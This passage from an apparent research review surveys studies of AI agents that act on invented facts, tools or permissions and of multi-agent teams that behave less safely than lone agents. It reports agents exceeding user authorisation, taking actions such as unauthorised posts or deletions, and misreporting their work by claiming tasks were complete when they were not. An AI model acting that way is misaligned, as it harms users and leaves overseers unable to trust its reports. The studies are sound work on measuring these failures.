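Two moves in Blocksworld show how far the definitions differ. Both start with the arm holding C, when the remaining steps are to put down C, pick up A, and stack A on B.

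| Definition | Pick up A while holding C | Put C back on A |
|---|---|---|
| *Agent Planning Benchmark*, when screening its test cases | No, a logic error | No |
| Shan and colleagues | Yes | No |
| Hammar and colleagues | Yes | Yes |

Putting C back breaks no rule, but it raises the number of remaining steps from three to four.

Rates based on these definitions cannot be compared. Hammar and colleagues report a hallucination probability of 2% when their system could decline to choose an action, and 6% when it could not. *Agent Planning Benchmark* reports invented facts or results in 3.8% of the plans that GPT-5 wrote. Only Hammar and colleagues count a useless step as a hallucination. Their rates are also per action, while the benchmark's is per plan. If each action independently had a 2% chance of being hallucinated, a plan with twelve actions would have about a 22% chance of containing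 at least one hallucinated action.

### Invented facts in ordinary plans

The *Agent Planning Benchmark* (June 2026) tests twelve models on 4,209 cases. In 1,109 of these, the model receives a request and a list of tools and must write the whole plan before carrying out any of it. Another model then judges the plan and records its errors. For five of the models, the table shows the percentage of plans that were correct and the percentage with each of four types of error. A plan can have more than one type of error.

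| Model | Correct | Invented facts or results | Logic errors | Broken constraints | Misused tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 74.5 | 3.8 | 6.3 | 16.4 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.3 | 2.7 | 6.9 | 16.7 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.1 | 5.3 | 11.4 | 24.4 | 3.2 |
| GPT-4o | 19.5 | 9.3 | 36.4 | 43.7 | 15.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 10.7 | 32.8 | 38.1 | 50.0 | 17.6 |

The leading models broke explicit constraints several times as often as they invented facts, so most of their bad plans were not hallucinated in the narrow sense. Some of the logic errors were missing prerequisites, though, and would count as hallucinations under Shan and colleagues' definition.

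In another 900 cases, the models saw a partly finished task, including the results of earlier tool calls, and had to choose the next one to three actions. None of the twelve models invented facts in more than 2.6% of its answers, and GPT-5 never did. Tool results probably leave less for a model to invent. But a plan with three actions or fewer also has fewer places for an error, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the tool results.

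False premises are more common in records of agents at work. Shan and colleagues studied 4,398 public runs in which the coding agent SWE-agent tried to fix reported software problems. Two annotators inspected suspicious tool calls along with the state of the files at the time, and a third settled disagreements. Of 120,801 calls, 9,595 (7.9%) had a false precondition, and 43.9% of runs contained at least one such call. About 43% of these calls relied on a file, folder or similar state that did not exist, and 42% relied on a missing Python package or an undefined name. Most of the rest used a tool in a form that the harness did not accept.

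The 43.9% figure depends on the mix of runs. Four fifths of the sampled runs failed, and hallucinated calls appeared in 46.6% of failed runs and 32.3% of successful ones. With equal numbers of failed and successful runs, the rate would be about 39%. Some of these calls may have been sensible guesses, since trying a path is one way to find out whether it exists.

A more important limitation is that Shan and colleagues looked for candidates only among calls that caused errors. They could find an imagined file, because opening it fails, but not an imagined permission that the harness never checks or an imagined test result that no later step looks up. Their 7.9% therefore covers only the false premises that an agent is most likely to detect.

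### Impossible tasks

Ordinary tasks also test planning incompletely because they usually supply everything the agent needs. *Agent Planning Benchmark* includes 400 tasks made impossible, for example by removing a necessary tool or making the request depend on information that the model could not get. The correct response was to decline.

| Model | Declined when the tool was missing | Declined when information was missing |
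|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 75% | 40% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 65% | 43% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 19% |

When a tool was missing, the request also ruled out substitutes such as estimating by eye. A model that went ahead therefore had to rely on a tool it didn't have or ignore the request's conditions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 invented facts in about 5% of ordinary plans, but it went ahead with 84% of the tasks that lacked a tool.

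Both numbers are useful because the risk in practice depends on how often a premise is false and how often the model fails to notice. If 1% of tasks lack a necessary tool and the model goes ahead with 84% of those, about 0.8% of all tasks will go wrong this way. In a company where half the tools have recently changed, the same model would fail far more often.

*MIRAGE-Bench*, an earlier benchmark from July 2025, also focuses on difficult moments. It classifies hallucinated actions by whether they are unfaithful to the task's instructions, the agent's own history, or what the environment shows. The benchmark runs agents until they reach a known trap, such as a button that is not on the page, and saves everything the agent can see at that point. It then gives each saved moment to a range of models, asks for the next action, and uses OpenAI's o4-mini to judge the answers. Models hallucinated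 in roughly 26% to 44% of cases overall. The rate was 35% to 65% when the goal was unachievable, and at most 15% when the trap was a distracting pop-up.

These rates come from moments that the researchers selected because they tend to cause trouble, so they do not show how often agents hallucinate in normal use. The judge also agreed with human labels on only about 76% of a sample of 160 answers. That much error could account for small differences between models, but not for the large differences between types of trap.

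Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested older models and found even worse performance on impossible tasks. They gave GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two versions of Gemini 2.0 a set of 50 tasks, ten of them impossible. A validator checked every action, so the scores did not depend on a judging model. The models correctly identified a task as impossible in only 32 of 360 attempts (8.9%). When they were asked only for a written plan, 13 of their 22 successes came from one puzzle, in which neither of a robot's grippers could pick up a ball. The models almost never declined any task, and wrongly declared a solvable one impossible only once in 1,440 attempts, so their failures were not occasional errors in a difficult choice.

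### Acting without checking

An agent can often avoid a false premise by checking the current state before it acts. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested whether agents do this by running the tasks in two ways. In the offline version, the model read a description of the task and wrote a complete plan. In the online version, it worked as an agent with tools for inspecting the state and tools for changing it. Any action with a false precondition ended the attempt.

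The online version should have been at least as easy as the offline one, because an agent could get the full task description with four queries, write the same plan it would have written offline, and carry it out. The researchers prove that this strategy does at least as well as offline planning if the agent has enough calls, and the call limit was high enough for every successful offline plan in the study.

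All four models still did worse online. GPT-4o had the best result in both settings, completing 31 of 40 solvable tasks offline, with a prompt that asked it to reason step by step, and 16 of 40 online. Only 7.3% of the agents' actions followed a fresh check of the state, although the instructions advised them to check when unsure. In 58% of the attempts in which an agent took any action, it never checked the state. About two thirds of the online attempts at solvable tasks ended because an action's preconditions were false.

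Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues suggest that the agents committed to one action at a time before they had a complete plan, and relied on beliefs about the state that they rarely checked. The lack of checking can't fully explain the results, because offline planners can't check the state at all and still did better.

Because one bad action ends the attempt, the online scores are worse than they would be in most coding work, where a harness returns an error and the agent tries again. But the rule is a fair model of irreversible actions. In the shop example, listing the backup folder takes one call, and an agent that deletes the orders table before making that call may be unable to undo the deletion.

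### Invented permissions

Alam, Ahad and colleagues (2026) measured false premises about permission in *HALLPERM*. They gave 16 models descriptions of six imitation tools, five of which had risky options that the descriptions left out. For example, the description of a file tool did not mention that the tool accepted "delete=true". The requests called for abilities that the descriptions did not offer, such as clearing old logs from a full disk. They counted how often a model used a risky hidden option and how often, in the text around its tool call, it claimed a privilege that nobody had granted.

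Models used a risky hidden option in six of 768 cases (0.78%), all involving three open models with 14 billion parameters or fewer. Models overall claimed a privilege they had not been granted in about 66% of cases, or about 79% excluding a weather tool with no risky options, where the rate was zero. In one case, Llama 3.1 8B was asked to run code outside the sandbox, a closed environment that limits what the code can reach. Its tool call contained only ordinary code, which the tool would have run inside the sandbox, but the model wrote in the accompanying text that the code would run outside with direct access to the files.

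The 66% is a poor estimate of how often agents would exceed their authority. Many requests named the forbidden privilege, so a model could score badly by repeating the user's words. In half the cases, the instructions also told the model to try its best with the tool even if the tool's description didn't include the necessary ability. This pressure can't explain the whole result, though, because the rate was slightly higher (67.3% against 64.6%) in the other half, where the instructions told the model to use only documented options and to inform the user if those were not enough. No tool ran in the experiment, and the researchers scored the model's text by searching for phrases such as "admin access" and having GPT-4o-mini judge the matches.

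The result matters mainly for the steps after the tool call. A check on the call's options would have passed more than 99% of these cases, including those where the text was false. A later step that relied on that text would then assume a permission that nobody had given.

### Invented outcomes

An agent can also invent the result of its own work. In *Agent-Diff*, Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026) built copies of four office services (Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar) and gave nine models 224 tasks in them, such as creating a calendar and inviting people to an event. They compared the services' databases before and after each run. A run passed only if it made every required change and no others, so an agent could not pass just by claiming success.

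In one run, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to put research files into a "hub" in Box, using API commands that Box introduced in July 2025. Without documentation, the agent tried the commands for a different feature, received empty responses, and reported that the task was complete. With the documentation, it used the right commands and checked the result.

The researchers then had Gemini 3 Flash label the errors in 4,032 runs, using a list that separates invented parameters, actions and outcomes. The share of runs with any type of hallucination was 21.2 percentage points lower when the agent had the relevant documentation. Documentation raised scores by an average of 19.0 points on the hub tasks, compared with 3.4 on other Box tasks, which used features that the models had probably seen in training. This suggests that models invent more when they lack the facts they need, which a harness can supply.

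In self-delegation, a fresh subagent has only the information in its brief and what it can find with its tools. If the parent leaves the documentation out of the brief, the subagent may invent things that the parent would not. Pysklo and colleagues tested agents working alone, so their results do not show how large this effect is.

### Whether stronger models do better

Stronger models are much better at planning itself. Corrêa (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, tested models on 360 new tasks based on an international planning competition and checked every solution with a validator. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks, compared with 234 for the best conventional planning program. GPT-5 performed about as well as the conventional programs, while GPT-3.5 solved none. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell when all meaningful names in the task descriptions were replaced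 with meaningless ones, but it remained competitive. The low scores in Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues' study are therefore weak evidence of current planning ability, especially since that team deliberately left out models trained to reason at length.

Results still vary between recent models. On PlanBench, another set of planning puzzles, *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports an average of about 97% for Gemini 3 Flash without help. GPT-5.4 did much worse alone than with a formal planning system, which raised its score to 100% on three of the four groups of tasks.

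However, these puzzles do not test the weakness that matters most for hallucinated plans. The description of a planning puzzle lists every object and rule, so a model that reads carefully has no gap to fill, whereas the shop's agent had to notice that nobody had confirmed the backup's existence. The evidence for improvement on that sort of problem is weaker. GPT-5 declined far more of the tasks with missing tools than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, but it still went ahead with 60% of the tasks with missing information. Two of the newer models in *HALLPERM*, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, never used a hidden option, yet they claimed privileges they had not been granted about as often as the small open models did.

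More reasoning may even make models invent tools more often. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) tests models on questions that need a particular tool, such as one for the current time in a named town, when the model has either no tools or only unsuitable ones. It finds that training which improves reasoning also makes models more likely to invent the missing tool. None of these studies includes the flagship models of late 2026, so it is an open question whether those models have overcome the problem.

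### From one instance to several

All these experiments measure failures within a single model instance. *MIRAGE-Bench* evaluates only the agent's next action, and the main tests in the *Agent Planning Benchmark* evaluate only the written plan. Shan and colleagues track agents for longer. In the 1,606 cases where they could measure recovery, agents that corrected the mistake needed a median of three steps. In 30.3% of cases, the agent never retried the failed action, continued for a median of 18 more steps, and eventually failed the task.

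In some of their online tests, Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues came closer to self-delegation by having a second call to the same model review each action before it was executed. False preconditions ended 66% of attempts at solvable tasks with the reviewer and 67% without it. The reviewer had the same history as the agent and could not inspect the state directly. This fits the theoretical argument that copies with the same information and tendencies are poor checks on one another, although four older models are a narrow basis for a general conclusion.

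Researchers can measure how often one instance starts a plan with a false premise if their tests include impossible tasks and false premises that cause no error. To measure how readily other instances adopt or drop that premise, they have to pass it on and observe what the next instance does.

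## Experiments on passing work between agents

In several experiments, teams of agents made less safe choices than a single agent running the same model. The gap ranged from almost nothing to 59 percentage points, depending on the model and the task, and researchers could often close it by organising the team differently. Most of this evidence concerns self-delegation rather than hallucinated plans, and it only approximates self-delegation because the researchers usually chose the number of agents and their roles in advance.

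### Teams compared with a single agent

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu et al., 2026) compared a single agent with teams in which every agent ran the same model, using the same twelve tasks, each of which set a business goal against an ethical one. In ten tasks, the agents wrote proposals for a consulting firm's clients, in scenarios based on conduct that US federal agencies had penalised, such as discriminatory lending. In the other two, they wrote software to recommend news and to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis.

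With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better than lone agents on the business goals but worse on ethics. The lone agents' consulting proposals scored 2.92 points higher on a seven-point ethics scale. Lone agents refused more often, and refusals received a perfect ethics score, but the difference was still 2.27 points without them. Human raters who scored 74 of the proposals blind also found the teams' work less ethical.

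The transcripts suggest two causes. When a manager agent split up the work, any ethical limit it left out of a subtask tended to disappear. Agents with broad roles raised concerns, while agents with narrow jobs such as financial projections did not. These concerns often had no effect because other agents ignored the objectors' emails and then stopped writing to them.

The gap depended heavily on the model. With Opus 4.5, it nearly vanished on the consulting and sepsis tasks but remained just as large on the news task. Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap for GPT-4.1 or GPT-5-Mini. These results left open whether better models would eventually remove the problem.

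In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested this with five Claude models in November 2026. In their version of the sepsis task, treating a patient costs $4,000, discharging one costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. The instructions call for a system that catches at least 95% of sepsis cases and costs at most $1,000 per patient on average.

No system can both stay within the $100,000 budget and catch 95% of the sepsis cases, so the agents have to choose how much safety to give up. If x of the 100 test patients receive treatment, the total cost is 4,000x + 500(100 − x) dollars, which is within budget only if x is 14 or less. Since 28 of the patients have sepsis, a system that keeps to the budget catches at most half of them. A system that catches 95% must treat at least 27 patients, which brings the average cost across all 100 patients to at least $1,445.

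In the basic team, a manager split the task into eight parts and gave each to a different coding agent. The coding agents could not message one another. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times per model. The table shows how many percentage points lower the team's safety score was than the lone agent's. On one task, the score is the share of sepsis cases caught. On the other, it is the share of recommended articles that are not misinformation.

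| Model | Sepsis task | News task |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, had teams that missed about 17 more of the 28 sepsis patients than the lone agent did, but it had the smallest gap of any model on the news task. Greater capability did not reliably reduce the gap, and a good result on one task was a poor predictor of the result on the other.

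These scores reflect a choice between two goals listed side by side in the instructions. A team that stays closer to the budget has not malfunctioned in the way that an agent with an imaginary backup has. Srinivasan and colleagues treat the lone agent's choice as the standard because that agent sees the whole problem. Someone who cares more about the budget might see less harm in the difference between the team and the lone agent, but testing only the lone agent would still miss a large change in behaviour.

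### Diffusion of responsibility

Social psychologists use the term "diffusion of responsibility" for people's tendency to do less about a problem when others could also deal with it. To look for something similar in agents, Srinivasan and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the transcripts of each run. It recorded whether any agent tested the finished system on real data (T), saw that it was harming patients (D), and tried to fix it (F). They then fitted this equation to the results, where T, D and F are each 1 for yes and 0 for no:

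safety score = effect of the model + effect of the team's design + aT + bD + cF

Without the last three terms, a lone agent scored 24.1 points higher than the basic team, averaged over the models. With them, the difference fell to 3.9 points. Comparing runs with the same record of testing, discovery and repair therefore removes about 84% of the gap.

The 84% figure is weaker evidence than the gap itself. The researchers assigned the team designs at random, so the designs caused the difference in scores. But they only observed the testing and repairs, which may partly reflect something else that varied between runs. On the news task, the three behaviours accounted for only 16% of the gap, and that share could have been due to chance.

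An agent that does only its assigned task may be following its instructions correctly. In the online shop, a subagent reviewing code might notice that nobody has checked the backup and do nothing, because backups are not part of its task. The same model working alone would have no other agent to leave the problem to.

### Which changes to the team helped

Srinivasan and colleagues tried to close the gap with separate reviewers, coding agents that reviewed one another, and review by the manager. None of these worked consistently, even when reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. Telling every coding agent that it was personally responsible for safety did not work reliably either. A group chat helped somewhat with Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 on the sepsis task.

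Putting one coding agent in charge of safety, with permission to change any file, was more effective, though results varied by model. The most reliable arrangement added a document in which the manager set out the system's safety requirements before dividing the work. With both, the team scored higher on safety than the lone agent on the sepsis task for four of the five models. On the news task, the team came within a few points of the lone agent for every model except Opus 4.6, where it was still 8 points behind.

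The two measures seem to work differently. The safety lead made testing and repair more common. The document had little effect on how often either happened, but it probably made the coding agents more cautious within their own parts.

A team can therefore be safer or less safe than a single agent running the same model. In self-delegation, however, the agent designs its own team. The manager in this experiment appointed a safety lead because the researchers told it to, and the results do not show how often an agent would appoint one unprompted.

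### Agents that serve different people

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, October 2026) studies agents whose users compete for the same resource. Each agent works for a different person, so the study is about interaction between agents, not self-delegation. It compares teams of these agents against a coordinator, a single agent that serves every user.

In one setting, between four and sixteen researchers shared a budget for running jobs overnight. The coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible value with Claude Opus 5, and a team whose agents could message one another achieved 30%. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10% with Claude Sonnet 5, and from 82% to 25% with GPT-5.6 Sol.

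In another setting, a group's agents placed a shared order or booking in which one user had a special request. In at least 94% of completed team runs, the request was sent to the agent that completed the order, but it reached that agent's context before the agent acted in only 47% to 67%. Blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages fixed 73% of the Opus 5 runs that had previously failed, compared with 46% when the researchers reran them without this change. Part of the failure therefore came from the harness, which delivered messages too late.

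In a third setting, a clinic, Opus 5 teams missed some patients' deadlines when details of an urgent case arrived over several calls. For 80% of those patients, at least one agent had all the relevant facts by the end of the run, so knowing the facts was often not enough. Three extra instructions, including one to book the patient before ending the call, raised the teams' overall success from 70.5% to 95.3%. The coordinator reached 84.3% without those instructions.

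Agents in the booking experiment also invented claims. In 58% of Opus 5 team runs and 53% of Sonnet 5 team runs, an agent asserted something about a person that its information did not support. Claude Opus 5 made these judgements, including those about its own runs, and the researchers did not check them against human judgements. They also did not establish that the invented claims caused the poor results, so the experiment is evidence that false claims enter shared work, but it does not show how much damage they do.

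### Copies that make the same choice

Groups can also do badly when each agent's behaviour looks the same as in a successful group. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents chose between services, and at most eight requests per group could succeed. In some groups, all nine agents saw the same random number, while in others each agent saw a different one. Both conditions used the same full set of numbers and prompts, distributed differently among the groups.

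For two of the models, agents chose each service at nearly the same overall rate in both conditions, but groups wasted much less capacity when the numbers within a group differed.

For example, suppose each of nine agents chooses service A when its random number falls in the lowest third of its range. If each agent draws its own number, about three usually choose A. If they all share one number, either all nine choose A or none do. Each agent chooses A a third of the time in both cases, so even a perfect measurement of the individual rate cannot distinguish a balanced group from an overloaded one.

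Self-delegation can easily create this condition, because a parent may give several subagents nearly identical briefs. But the agents in the experiment did not share a parent, so the size of the effect under self-delegation is unknown.

### How a wrong first step travels

*Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) tracked wrong answers through a chain of three agents. A planner gave a first answer, an executor worked on the problem after seeing that answer, and a critic reviewed the result. The "plan" was only an answer to a multiple-choice question, so this is a simplified test of how an error in a real plan would spread. Barrak tested eight combinations of GPT-4o, a Claude Sonnet model and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 673 questions about logic, code and exam subjects.

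Barrak concluded that the planner's error rate was the strongest predictor of failure. This result follows partly from the scoring rule, which counts every wrong final answer as the planner's error unless a later agent changed a right answer to a wrong one.

Reid and colleagues cite the study as evidence that later agents correct only a small fraction of earlier errors. The reported repair rates look low, at between 1.3% and 10%, but Barrak does not make clear whether they are shares of all the questions or only of those the previous agent got wrong. The totals are easier to interpret. Across 5,384 runs, about 900 first answers and about 690 final answers were wrong, so the later agents reduced the number of wrong answers by a little under a quarter.

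Most of that improvement came when GPT-4o, the weakest planner, went first. The number of errors then fell from 403 to 235, but it did not fall when Gemini, the strongest planner, went first. A later agent can correct a plan if it is better at the problem than the planner, but a parent and its subagents often run the same model.

Claude working alone answered 54% of the code questions correctly, while a chain of three Claude agents that passed answers in a fixed format got 98% right. About 96% of Claude's first answers in those chains were already correct, so nearly all the improvement came before a second agent had done anything.

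*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case closer to a hallucinated plan. In a chain of agents estimating a probability, the later agents produced a confident figure without checking that the earlier ones had found substantial evidence. In a second case, criticism from other agents suppressed a correct minority view. These individual cases illustrate how a bad premise can survive several agents, but they don't show how often this happens.

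Reid and colleagues cite a widely repeated figure that about one in three failures of multi-agent systems comes from miscoordination, such as withholding information or not asking for clarification. The figure comes from MAST, a 2025 taxonomy of failures. MAST drew on 1,642 annotated runs of seven multi-agent frameworks, according to *ToMAS* (2026), a pilot benchmark of how well agents track what others know. The figure is a share of failures, so it does not establish whether a single agent would have failed less often on the same tasks.

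### When the checker shares the mistake

Two studies measured how often different models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. If they had chosen at random among the three wrong options, they would have agreed 33% of the time. Among 349 models answering questions with more options, the rate was 42%, against about 13% by chance.

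Suppose a second model reviews the planner by answering each question itself and flagging any answer that differs from the planner's. It misses an error only if it gives the same wrong answer. If it also gets half of the planner's failed questions wrong, and 60% of those wrong answers match the planner's, it misses 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%, of the planner's errors. This is lower than the 60% agreement rate because the reviewer answers the other half of those questions correctly.

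Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. When two closely related versions of Meta's Llama were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time. The study did not test copies of one model, which may well share even more of their errors.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) has the same implication for voting. It found that models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%.

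All of these are multiple-choice questions, so the results apply best to a reviewer that only rereads a plan without using tools to check it.

### Going beyond what the user allowed

Delegation also depends on whether an agent stays within the authority it receives. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents AuthorizationBench, which tests this between a user and one agent, the first link in a delegation chain. The benchmark has 286 tasks based on 44 documented cases in which agents exceeded their instructions. In one task, the user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum, but does not authorise it to post there. If the agent solves the problem but also posts a reply, it has completed the task and exceeded its authority.

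Zhang and colleagues ran four models at two levels of reasoning effort in three harnesses, for a total of 6,864 runs. The agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of them. The rate was almost the same at low (19.3%) and high (19.1%) reasoning effort. Of the runs that completed the task, 19.1% included an unauthorised action. For some models, the rate varied by harness. GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its authority in about 14% of runs in two harnesses and 18.9% in the third.

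The 19.2% is not an estimate for everyday use, because each task includes a known temptation, such as a stored note or a message that encourages the agent to overstep, and the test environment is deliberately set up to allow the forbidden action. But the benchmark can also miss unauthorised actions, since it counts only those its makers specified beforehand.

Agents that consulted the user before finishing exceeded their authority in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. The difference remained after adjustment for model, harness, effort and subject area. However, the agents chose when to ask, so those that asked could simply have been more cautious to begin with. The simulated user also answered every question and refused every proposal outside the agreed scope, which a busy person may not do.

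Failures along a chain of subagents are not independent, because a subagent gets its instructions from a parent that may already have misunderstood its own authority, so this rate should not be multiplied across links. If the parent writes that the user has approved a deletion, the subagent may follow its brief and still do something the user never allowed. Reid and colleagues list this as a risk factor because agents tend to assume that requests from other agents have approval. A chain could also be safer than one link if the parent gives a narrow brief or the harness removes the tools needed to overstep. AuthorizationBench is a starting point for measuring the first link, but measuring later links would require testing them within the chain.

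### When extra agents help

Extra agents do improve some results, as in the teams with a safety lead and the million-step puzzle solved by voting. Paliskara and colleagues note that multi-agent systems have also raised scores on standard benchmarks, but that a single agent often does as well as a team of similar agents. *ToMAS* concludes from earlier work that simpler systems generally do better when the budget for money and computing is the same. A team may therefore beat a single agent because it uses more computation rather than because it divides the work.

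These comparisons leave out the agent's own decision to start subagents, which is an important part of self-delegation. Li and colleagues included that decision in their tests of coding agents and found that subagents helped on some long tasks and hurt on short bug fixes. But they mainly measured whether the finished programs worked, which does not capture harm done along the way, such as an unauthorised deletion. Srinivasan and colleagues measured safety but chose the team's size and roles themselves. An experiment could combine the two methods by letting the agent decide when to delegate and comparing the harm it causes with and without subagents.

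### Which results show a distinct risk

The experiment with shared random numbers most clearly meets the test for a distinct risk. Individual agents behaved almost identically in the two conditions, so measuring their average behaviour could not have predicted the difference between the groups. The only harm was wasted capacity, but the same pattern could occur whenever several copies respond to one signal.

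The safety gaps that Srinivasan and colleagues found also pass the test. The same model behaved differently when it was responsible for one part of a task, and changing the division of responsibility changed the outcome. A tester could measure part of the problem by giving one coding agent its brief and a visibly unsafe system, then seeing whether it intervenes. That would not reveal whether any agent in the team had run the finished system, which depends on how the manager divided the work.

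The results of Paliskara and colleagues count as evidence of a risk from interaction between agents, because the failures involved agents waiting for, overriding or not hearing from one another. They provide little evidence about subagents that all work for one user.

Correlated errors are a borderline case. A tester can find them without letting the models interact, by giving each model the same questions and comparing the answers. The tester could not detect them from each model's error rate alone, so a system that relies on one model to check another needs this comparison. Barrak's chains are also a borderline case, because the planner's first mistake is a single-model failure, but its chance of persisting depends on which agents follow.

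Neither AuthorizationBench nor the MAST figure meets the criterion. AuthorizationBench measures a failure of one agent working for one user, and the MAST figure has no single-agent comparison.

The evidence for a distinct risk is therefore stronger for self-delegation than for hallucinated plans. The team experiments show that dividing work can change how safely a model behaves, although the model did not choose the division itself. On hallucinated plans, they show that later agents often leave an early mistake uncorrected. None of these team comparisons tested whether a team given a false premise, such as an imaginary backup, does more damage than a single agent given the same one.

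## What users report

Users of AI agents often complain about false progress reports and agents that keep running without accomplishing anything, but seldom about subagents. Their accounts show that self-delegation and hallucinated plans both cause problems outside the laboratory, but not how often. The accounts also rarely show whether testing a single instance would have caught the problem, because users usually see the result and not the exchange between instances that led to it.

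### Complaints on Reddit

Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, analysed 163,487 Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026. They looked for "agentic delegation failures", in which an agent handles a task in a way its user did not expect. "Delegation" here means a person giving a task to an agent. Delegation from an agent to subagents is only one of their 23 categories of failure.

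The posts came from eight communities, several devoted to coding tools. The researchers built a first list of categories from 120 posts that described failures, then had GPT-5.1 search larger samples for kinds of failure missing from the list, which added six categories. A classifier based on the same model then labelled every post and found 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts (2.7% of the total).

To check the classifier, two researchers labelled 95 posts without seeing its labels. About 95% of the labels it assigned were correct (a precision of 0.95), and it found about two thirds of the failures that the researchers found (a recall of 0.66). They had set it to label a failure only when fairly confident, which raises precision but lowers recall. Recall may be even lower across the whole collection, because the classifier had already flagged 70 of the 95 test posts.

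Mittal and colleagues left out complaints that an agent was not good enough at a task, such as failing to fix a bug. Their figures therefore probably miss any user who saw only broken code and never learned that the agent had relied on a file that didn't exist.

### Which complaints match a hallucinated plan

None of the 23 categories is the same as a hallucinated plan. The table gives the closest ones, along with the category for subagents.

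| Complaint | Instances | Share | Relation to the two behaviours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstated environment | 213 | 3.2% | Hallucinated plan, if the agent's next steps rely on the claim |
| Misstated tools | 204 | 3.1% | Hallucinated plan, if the agent relies on a tool it lacks |
| Failure to adapt to changes | 35 | 0.5% | Hallucinated plan, if the plan still needs the old state |
| Unexpected plan | 117 | 1.8% | Often a workable plan that the user didn't want |
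| Misreported actions | 679 | 10.3% | False premise, if later work relies on the report |
| Acting without asking | 276 | 4.2% | Imagined consent, or no thought of consent at all |
| Running on without progress | 1,017 | 15.4% | Cause usually unclear |
| Unsanctioned delegation | 42 | 0.6% | Self-delegation beyond what the user allowed |

The first three categories add up to 452 instances, or 6.8%, but many of these are not hallucinated plans. In a hallucinated plan, an agent attempts something impossible, but an agent can also misstate its tools by denying one that it has. In one post, an agent with a working Gmail connection told its user that it couldn't send email.

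Despite its name, the category of unexpected plans is a poor match for hallucinated plans. One user complained that an agent kept proposing unnecessary parts, including a new email service when the project already had one. The agent may have wrongly believed that no service existed, or it may have preferred to build its own. In another example, an agent translates a document by writing several scripts when the user wanted it to edit the file directly, which is clumsy but doesn't depend on anything that is missing. The researchers wrote this example from real posts for use in a survey.

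Misreported actions are far more common in the posts, but they count here only if later work relies on the false report. One user found that an agent had reported updating 15 files when it had updated only 14. That would have led to a hallucinated plan if the agent had then relied on its report to release the software.

When an agent keeps running without making progress, that is weak evidence of either behaviour. A user watching a progress indicator can't tell whether the agent keeps retrying a command that doesn't exist or several subagents are waiting for one another.

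### Why the shares are not rates

Unsanctioned delegation accounts for 0.6% of reported failures. We can't infer from this how likely an agent is to misuse subagents on a given task, because the data exclude successful tasks and failures that users didn't post about.

People choose what to post, and they can post only about what they notice. Suppose two failures each happen 1,000 times, and users notice 800 cases of the first and 50 of the second. If they report one in ten of those cases on Reddit, there would be 80 reports of the first failure and five of the second, although the two are equally common.

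Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 frequent users of agents, 45% of them software engineers, to test how well the Reddit figures match users' experience. For each of five categories, participants read a definition and a scenario of about 150 words, then said whether the failure had happened to them, how serious it was, and how easy it was to notice. Between 14 and 17 participants rated each category.

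The ranking of failures on Reddit had almost no relation to the ranking by participants' experience (the rank correlation was 0.03, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means unrelated ones). For example, the Reddit posts contained 163 reports of agents exposing private information, which one of 14 participants had experienced. There were 90 reports of agents giving in to a user who was wrong, and 15 of 17 participants had experienced this. With so few raters per category, a moderate relationship could have been missed by chance, but the result doesn't support using a failure's share of Reddit reports to estimate how often it happens.

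Before showing participants any scenarios, Mittal and colleagues asked them to describe a time when an agent had let them down. Only 36 of the 73 described a specific delegation failure, and together they mentioned 14 of the 23 categories. After participants read the scenarios, each of the 23 categories was familiar to at least one of them from experience. Surveys that rely on unprompted recall will therefore miss many failures that users have seen.

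### False reports in session logs

Session logs avoid some of these problems because they record the work itself. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, examined 20,574 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents. A language model searched the logs for moments when a developer corrected or objected to what the agent had done. A second pass discarded cases the evidence did not support, leaving 16,118 episodes.

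Agents misreported their own work in 22.6% of the episodes, typically by claiming success too early. This share grew between February 2025 and April 2026, although the rate of all failures per user message fell. The 22.6% figure is more than twice the share of misreported actions on Reddit, but the two figures are based on different categories, and one episode in the logs can have several labels. Both collections suggest that false reports are among the failures users encounter most often.

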